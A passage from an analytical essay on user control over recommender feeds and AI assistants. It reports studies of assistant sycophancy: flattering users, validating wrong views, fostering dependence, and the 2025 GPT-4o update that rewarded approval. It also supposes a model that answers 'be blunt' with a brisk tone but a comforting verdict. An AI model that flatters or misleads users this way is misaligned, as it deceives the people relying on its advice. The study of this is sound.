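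Someone with anorexia who is trying to recover may not really want the diet videos she asks for during a relapse. She resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and a platform that had recorded her earlier request to avoid diet content could ask her which request to follow. But some people with anorexia don't want to recover, and they may already know the risks. It is unclear how Thaler and Sunstein's test applies to them, because we would have to decide whether the imagined chooser with perfect self-control still has the illness, and that decision would largely determine what she chooses.

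A platform that refuses such a request should therefore justify the refusal by the danger to the user's health, not by a claim to know her true preferences. Refusing on health grounds is hard paternalism unless the illness makes her choice less than voluntary, which is a medical question that a recommender is poorly equipped to answer. The case for refusing is much stronger when the user is a child, since Mill's argument does not cover children.

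Even a justified rule for refusing requests would affect people it was not meant to protect. Suppose that 100,000 adults ask for diet videos and 5,000 of them have an eating disorder. A model that identified 80% of those 5,000 and flagged 10% of the others would flag 4,000 people with a disorder and 9,500 without one, so about 70% of the refusals would be mistakes. The model would also have to infer a medical condition, and Stray and colleagues note that respect for privacy may be a reason not to look for signs of disease even when early help would be useful.

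Limiting how many extreme diet videos the feed recommends in a row wouldn't require diagnosing anyone. Adults could still search for them, but the recommender wouldn't supply two hundred in a month. The limit would slightly frustrate some healthy dieters, but that seems reasonable if it protects people who could be seriously harmed.

### When a feed suits its user and harms other people

Premise 7 is that if the results are good for each person who chooses, they are good enough overall. A man who enjoys posts mocking a refugee family in his town could ask for more of them, get what he asked for and still be glad of it a year later. Premises 1 to 6 could all be true in his case. The family can mute the posts on their own accounts, but none of their settings change what he and his neighbours see.

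Public debate can suffer even when each person's feed does very little damage. Suppose that in a town of 1,001 people, a hostile political feed gives its user 5 units of enjoyment but makes him slightly ruder, which takes 0.01 units from each of the 1,000 others. If everyone chooses that feed, each person gains 5 units and loses 10. Anyone who switched feeds alone would give up the 5 and still lose the 10. In Milli's audit of Twitter, readers' own preferences produced a calmer feed partly by removing their opponents' posts, so private satisfaction and public debate could plausibly conflict.

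The size of such harms is much less clear. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by 16 specialists in recommender systems, acknowledges that studies of social media and overall political polarization have had mixed results. It describes systemic harms as ones that tend to be widespread and hard to reverse, to arise from feedback between recommenders and other people or institutions, and to undermine important rights or institutions. It also quotes Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 observation that posts close to breaking Facebook's rules get more engagement even from people who say afterwards that they don't like them. If he is right, explicit control could also benefit people who never use it, because creators have less reason to produce this material when enough users ask for less of it.

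But such a benefit depends on users disliking content that harms others. When they like that content, someone else has to act. One option is "bridging", which favours posts that people from different social groups approve of. Some platforms use a version of it to select user-written notes that add context to posts. A feed built this way would serve a public aim that an individual user might not share.

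The main objection is that whoever chooses the public aim gains power over speech. Governments may treat criticism as harm, companies may bury opinions that threaten their profits, and either may be wrong. Mill argued that people who silence an opinion assume their own infallibility, and that even false opinions help others understand why true ones are true. Chinese law shows the danger, since the rules that let users delete their tags also require platforms to promote "mainstream values". A mistake by a central body affects everyone's feed, unlike a user's bad choice, which mostly affects her own.

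This is a good reason to limit central control, but not to have none, because a company already ranks the posts. Mill himself thought the same words could be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. He would let a newspaper claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but would allow punishment for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. A recommender can assemble something like that mob by sending a post to the people most likely to be enraged by it. If it doesn't send them the post, anyone who looks for the post can still find it.

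The distinction may also matter in law. Moehring and colleagues report that in late 2024 a federal judge in California distinguished the parts of a feed that convey a point of view, such as moderation decisions, from functional parts, such as optimizing for time spent. A rule against maximizing viewing time would give officials less power over opinion than a rule against "divisive" posts, but it would also do less about the man who sincerely wants to see the refugee family mocked.

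### Why some default is unavoidable

However many choices a platform offers, a new user has to see something first. Engagement ranking, chronological order and a list of popular videos are all possible defaults. Even if the company requires her to choose at sign-up, it still decides which options to list and in what order. Such cases don't make paternalism unavoidable, though Thaler and Sunstein conclude that they do. A company that picks the most profitable default isn't being paternalistic, because it isn't acting for the user's good.

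People's failure to change a default doesn't show that they approve of it, as the pre-ticked cookie boxes showed. People can also value something more because they were given it. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. By analogy, people might be equally reluctant to give up whichever feed they start with, whether it's an engagement feed or a calmer one. If so, asking users of each feed whether they want to switch would make both defaults look popular.

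The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, whose work Infante and colleagues discuss, object that defaults push people without giving them reasons, which reduces their control over their own decisions. A platform can partly meet this objection by stating what the default is for, making it easy to opt out and saving that choice. It should also consider who would be hurt by a bad default and never change it, such as a thirteen-year-old who gets hundreds of diet videos and may not realize that anything needs fixing.

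### The "Better Feeds" proposal

*Better Feeds*, published in March 2025 by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, directly addresses the question of defaults. In it, Moehring and colleagues argue that engagement ranking and chronological order are not the only options, and that recommenders should serve "long-term value to users". They define this as people's deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences, and explicitly connect it with the reflective "System 2".

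Their proposals differ by jurisdiction because American law gives companies strong speech rights.

| | United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | Platforms must offer a feed designed for long-term value | That feed must be the default |
| Minors | That feed must be the default, or a non-personalized one if the platform knows too little about what minors value | The same |
| Requests to see or block kinds of content | Platforms must honour them | The same |
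| Experiments lasting 12 months or more | Platforms must run them continuously and publish audited results | The same |

Platforms would also have to disclose how they measure long-term value, how they judge the teams that build recommenders, and roughly how much weight each input gets. They would report the weights only by quartile, so outsiders could spot a user's request that counts for almost nothing but might miss a moderate change in its weight.

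Platforms could learn what people value from their settings, from surveys, or from panels of users who discuss the question at length. Moehring and colleagues consider settings the best evidence but recognize that few people use them. For everyone else, platforms could predict long-term value from other people's answers. Regret would serve as a check, since a platform is probably failing if many users wish they had spent less time on it.

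The experiments are meant to change what companies aim for. Each year, a platform would withhold its design changes from a representative group of users, then compare that group with everyone else on satisfaction, measures such as wellbeing, and activity after one, six and twelve months. If half of users are satisfied, about 20,000 survey answers from the group without the changes would usually be enough to detect a one-percentage-point difference, provided the other group is much larger. An independent auditor would check that the company hadn't let the old version deteriorate to make the new one look good.

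A year-long comparison could reveal changes that raise viewing at first but leave people unhappy later. It couldn't show that either version is good, because the held-back group would usually have an engagement feed too. Retention is also a doubtful measure of value. People may stay active out of habit or, like many of the students on TikTok, because everyone else does. The surveys and wellbeing measures should count for more than retention.

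When users state their preferences, the proposal respects their judgement more than current platforms do, because it would oblige companies to act on their requests. For users who state none, its default would replace a guess based on their own clicks with one based partly on what other people say they value. That guess could be better, but it isn't the user's own decision. *Better Feeds* (2025), a guide from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, calls this default a best practice even if it sacrifices short-term engagement.

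Infante and colleagues' objection also applies to the definition of long-term value, which sides with the reflective self before anyone has asked the user. If the colleague's default feed gave her news after every late shift because people like her say they value being informed, it would be replacing her judgement. Infante and colleagues suggest treating such models as useful simplifications, without claiming to have found people's real preferences. A platform could adopt the long-term default on those terms, tell users how it works and let them turn it off permanently. It could then survey people who had used both feeds for several months, instead of assuming that the reflective self would approve.

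Moehring and colleagues give the example of someone who uses a control to see fewer unhealthy diet videos, where honouring her request also serves her long-term interests. The hardest case is an adult with an eating disorder who asks for more of them. The duty to honour requests then conflicts with the aim of long-term value, and *Better Feeds* has no rule for deciding between them.

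## The same question for AI assistants

People also ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for things that may be bad for them. Assistants write answers instead of ranking posts, and users can tell them in ordinary sentences how to behave. Explicit control therefore looks easier with a steerable assistant, one whose tone, aims or behaviour the user can set, than with a feed. But companies train assistants partly on what users reward, and users often reward answers that please them. This can lead to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

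### How ratings can teach an assistant to please

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. A model first learns from example answers. It then writes responses to prompts, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals reflect whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users, among other things. Their relative weights shape the model's behaviour, much as ranking weights shape a feed.

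A simple version has only two signals:

reward = quality + w × probability of a thumbs-up

Suppose a user describes her plan to put her savings into a café, and an answer's reward is its quality score plus w times the share of users who would give it a thumbs-up. In this invented example, a candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and would get a thumbs-up from half of users, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and would get one from 90%. The candid answer earns the higher reward only if w is below 0.75. When w is 0.5, the candid answer earns 1.05 and the flattering one earns 0.95. When w is 1, they earn 1.3 and 1.4. A company that gives thumbs-up ratings too much weight could therefore train a model to flatter people without deciding to.

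Continued use is a proxy with similar faults. A user may return because the last answer solved her problem or because it made her feel clever. Someone who got a complete answer to a tax question may have no reason to come back.

Human ratings, which researchers have blamed for sycophancy since at least 2023, don't always favour agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human choices between answers. In two of them, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 and 8.6 percentage points. In the third, which sampled people from five countries to capture diverse values, the gap was only 1.5 points. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, and agreement in those cases isn't sycophantic.

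The exceptions are important, though. When users made unsound claims about morality or their relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, whereas people in the five-country collection slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Who the raters are and what they think they are judging can therefore matter as much as whether ratings are used.

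Replacing human raters with software doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who did this work at Meta, had a language model write scoring guides for values such as supportiveness. The guide for supportiveness rewarded answers that validated users' views. The researchers then trained a small model on guides for 20 values chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% when the guides rewarded the opposite values. The effect is modest, but it appeared without user ratings or any request for sycophancy.

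### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of this kind happened at OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before the user types anything. On Monday it began replacing the whole update with the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

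The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. Each looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

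OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before launch. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it judged the model partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of approval that the new signal had rewarded in training.

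OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The company promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer users more control, including a choice of personalities. It later added that it would test for sycophancy before releases and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. These measures matter more than the choice of personalities, because people who enjoyed the flattery had little reason to look for a setting that would remove it.

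### What people like and what it does to them

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied how often assistants flatter people and how people respond. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every poster to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

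In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read an answer that either supported or criticized them. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat with GPT-4o. The researchers had told one version of the model to treat the person's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified. The table compares the supportive version with the critical one.

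| Measure | Imagined dispute | Real dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the assistant again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

In the real-dispute experiment, people mentioned objectivity about equally often when describing the supportive and critical versions, so they apparently didn't recognize the support as bias. But the critical version was biased too, because it was instructed to find the person's conduct "morally unacceptable" whatever had happened. Some people may have preferred the supportive version because the critical one was unfair. The experiment shows that people reward support more than condemnation, and a useful next step would be to compare both with a fair adviser.

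The results also bear on premise 7, that what is good for each person who chooses is good enough overall. A man who asks his assistant to take his side may be delighted with it, while his sister, who has no setting that can change his assistant, waits for an apology he now thinks he doesn't owe her.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use instead. They used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude by whether they could lead people to believe false things, hand over their moral judgements, or let the assistant make personal decisions for them. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

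They then analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. When there were signs that the harm had happened, ratings depended on the kind of harm. People who had acted on the assistant's advice against their own values, for example by sending a former partner messages it had drafted, often expressed regret and rated these conversations well below average. People who had adopted false beliefs, such as that someone was conspiring against them, still gave above-average ratings.

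A company can therefore use regret to detect a message that a user wishes she hadn't sent, but not a delusion she still holds. Also, only some users leave ratings, and the ratings can't show how the same person would have rated a more careful answer.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, software that predicts which answers people will prefer and supplies a reward signal in training. It had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 prompts designed to get an assistant to take over someone's judgement, choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how often this happened. Using a broader standard than raw ratings may remove most of the incentive they create for this behaviour, without discouraging it.

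Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. The researchers then randomly assigned people to four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth had no special instructions.

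When a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer, the accurate version still answered 81.9% of questions correctly, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. But when 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with these assistants, they rated the accurate version lower than the ordinary one on both satisfaction (3.76 vs. 4.41 out of 5) and trust (3.73 vs. 4.26). They didn't rate the sycophantic versions higher than the ordinary one, which was already quite agreeable.

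This looks like the gap between stated and revealed preferences in feeds, though the gap may be smaller here than it seems. The instructions changed the assistant's manner as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have objected to the tone. They also discussed matters of opinion, where they couldn't see the accuracy advantage measured in the other test. Nobody had asked for the accurate version, and someone who chooses a frank assistant might like it better than someone who gets one by chance.

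### What users can set and what they can't

ChatGPT lets users write custom instructions, which apply across conversations, and choose among ready-made personalities. Memory lets an assistant carry details from one conversation to the next. Together these settings partly meet premises 3 and 6. A person can write "point out the weakest step in my argument" even if no menu offers that option, and can write it once instead of adjusting five feeds every week.

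*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how people use these settings to reduce flattery. About 8% of the user discussions it covers concerned custom prompts or instructions for this. One user told the assistant to challenge faulty reasoning and gently correct factual errors. Another found that telling it what to do worked better than telling it what not to do. A third changed "You are" to "Be" and got responses that sounded robotic. These people had already noticed the problem and cared enough to discuss it, so the share of all users who write such instructions is probably much lower. The trial and error also suggests that people still have some difficulty saying what they want, even when they can use plain language.

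Developers publish rules that limit what users can change. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy and distinguishes rules that users can't override from defaults, such as tone, that they can. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, users can ask Claude to swear or to give blunt, even harsh, feedback. If there are no signs of risk, they can also ask it to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles. But the constitution rules out even white lies, and it tells Claude not to flatter people or try to make them rely on it.

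A user who asks for flattery can therefore get some of what she wants. Someone writing a first novel might ask for only encouragement until the draft is finished, and an assistant can praise what is good in each chapter without lying. She knows she asked for encouragement, so she can discount the praise. Flattery by default is worse, because users may mistake it for an independent opinion. If the novelist later asks whether the book is ready to send to publishers, the assistant should answer honestly, even though she hasn't withdrawn her earlier instruction.

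Published rules show what a company intends, but they can fail in practice. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update.

### Whether an instruction works

Premise 5 is that the system will obey. The evidence from 2026 is more encouraging for assistants than for most feed controls, although obedience has side effects. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) tested eight widely used models in 500 situations, such as a frustrated manager who wants to accuse a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose. Another model played the user, sending five messages and often pressing for a preferred answer. A separate model judged whether the assistant was sycophantic and whether it was cold, for example by ignoring or misrepresenting the user's feelings.

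The table gives the share of tests that two of the models failed under three system prompts.

| Instructions to the model | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Be accurate and warm | 24.9% | Under 2% | 8.2% | Under 2% |

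The accuracy prompt substantially reduced sycophancy in all eight models but also made them colder. The third prompt, tried on four models, avoided most of this loss of warmth, but the researchers had tuned it to their own scoring rules, so it might work less well elsewhere. They had also designed the situations to be difficult, so the failure rates don't describe ordinary conversations. A user who types "don't flatter me" gives the model far less guidance than these prompts did.

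In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) got worse results with two older models. They compared each model's answers when it knew the user's opinion with its answers when it didn't. Telling Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, not to be sycophantic barely changed its bias. GPT-4.1 overcorrected and became biased against the user. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but the two studies also measured different things. A model can stop giving in to pressure and still be unable to judge a dispute as if it didn't know which side the user was on.

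Christian and Mazor had more success when they gave a model the answer from a copy of itself that had never seen the user's opinion. Users can do something similar. The man who has fallen out with his sister could open a new conversation with memory switched off and describe the quarrel without saying which of the two he is.

An instruction may also have less effect as a conversation gets longer. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the assistant's first reply. A high share would be expected even without such a decline, because failures spread evenly over five replies would put 80% after the first, and the simulated users were meant to keep up the pressure.

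Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a short description of the user made models more likely to agree inappropriately, by 7 percentage points on average. The effect dropped to 3.9 points when about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of unrelated technical conversation followed the description. They didn't test instructions, but one such as "be blunt" might weaken in the same way. A company could counter this cheaply by periodically repeating the user's instructions to the model.

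### When the assistant influences what it is told to do

Memory can work against an explicit instruction. In the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the short descriptions of users increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, even though they contained no request for agreement. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) started with answers that were already sycophantic and reversed the preference in the user's stored profile. The answer switched sides in 94.8% of cases.

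A user who lets an assistant remember her politics to avoid explaining them again may therefore also make it more likely to agree with her. But memory doesn't worsen every kind of sycophancy. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), personal details made models more emotionally validating and more hesitant, but no more likely to accept the user's account of the situation.

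Assistants can also influence the users who instruct them. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) studied spoken conversations in which an assistant either argued for a position or took no side. Sycophancy made people feel that the assistant shared their views, especially when it argued for a position. People's impressions of how persuasive it was didn't match the measured changes in their opinions. Someone whose views have shifted without her noticing could then write an instruction that reflects the assistant's influence, and the assistant would follow it faithfully. Opinions can also shift without flattery. In the discussions run by Naveed and Fain, people changed their opinion ratings about 37% of the time, with no significant difference between the accurate and sycophantic assistants.

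People can also come to feel that they can't do without an assistant. Sharma and colleagues describe users who asked an assistant whether to shower or eat first, and who worried about running out of messages. In about a quarter of the groups of conversations with moderate or severe reliance, users had no other support or had rejected it. Someone in that position might sincerely ask for an assistant that is always affectionate and never suggests talking to anyone else. Granting this request would satisfy premise 5 but could deepen the person's isolation.

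China regulates this risk separately from feeds, in rules on human-like AI services that took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration published in December 2025 covered services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. Under the draft, providers could not make dependence a design goal and had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Users can easily dismiss a reminder, as TikTok's teenage users found. A ban on designing for dependence could do more because it applies whatever the user has asked for, but regulators would have to determine whether people rely on a service because it is useful or because it was designed to make them dependent.

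### "Be blunt with me"

Suppose the nurse is applying to become a ward manager. On a free morning, she writes "Be blunt with me" in her assistant's settings. Over the next two weeks, she pastes in drafts of her application after late shifts. She gives a thumbs-down when the assistant lists their faults and a thumbs-up when it tells her she will be fine.

Her ratings could mean that she wants honest criticism in a kinder tone, or wants it only when she is rested. She may also have changed her mind about wanting it, or may have wanted all along to be someone who enjoys blunt criticism. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't show which of these is true, and only a change of mind would be a reason to stop telling her what is wrong with the application.

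The assistant should therefore keep following her instruction about substance and use the ratings to adjust its manner. It could say that the second paragraph never mentions managing people while acknowledging that she has just worked twelve hours. Pulipaka's results suggest that current models can often do both. If the thumbs-down ratings continue, it should ask her, preferably on another free morning, whether she still wants the setting. If she types "not tonight, please", it should follow that newer instruction and wait until tomorrow. Ignoring that request would be paternalistic in a way that discounting a thumbs-down rating is not. If she seems to be in danger, her safety matters more than the application.

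This may be harder for a model than it sounds. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. When a user begs for reassurance late at night, that message could easily influence the model more than a setting from two weeks earlier.

A blunt assistant may also help her less than she hopes. In a second experiment, Naveed and Fain had 198 people revise emails with an assistant's feedback. People who got accurate feedback added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those who got mildly sycophantic feedback, but their finished emails were not measurably better. The emails were simple, and candid advice might help more with a job application.

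Training the next model is a different decision because it affects everyone who will use it. This table uses invented figures for the reactions of many users who asked for bluntness.

| Reply | Thumbs-up that evening | Glad of it a month later | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt and cold | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Blunt and considerate | 55% | 75% | 65% |
| Soothing | 80% | 35% | 57.5% |

If the company trains only on that evening's ratings, the soothing reply earns much more reward. The blunt and considerate reply earns more once the later answers make up more than about 38% of the reward. Later answers are slower and more expensive to collect, and they can also mislead. The nurse may judge the advice by whether she got the job, and people who have adopted a false belief may be glad of it for years. The company would also need to check independently whether the criticism was accurate and whether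 the reply did what the user had asked. Thumbs would still be useful for spotting broken or rude replies.

Training on the evening ratings would make the next model too gentle and would also teach it what people reward after they have written "be blunt". It might learn to respond to that phrase with a brisk style and a comforting verdict. It could then open with "I'll be honest with you" and tell the nurse that her application is excellent. Her setting would be a cosmetic control, changing the tone but not the verdict, and she would be less likely to notice the problem than if the setting did nothing.
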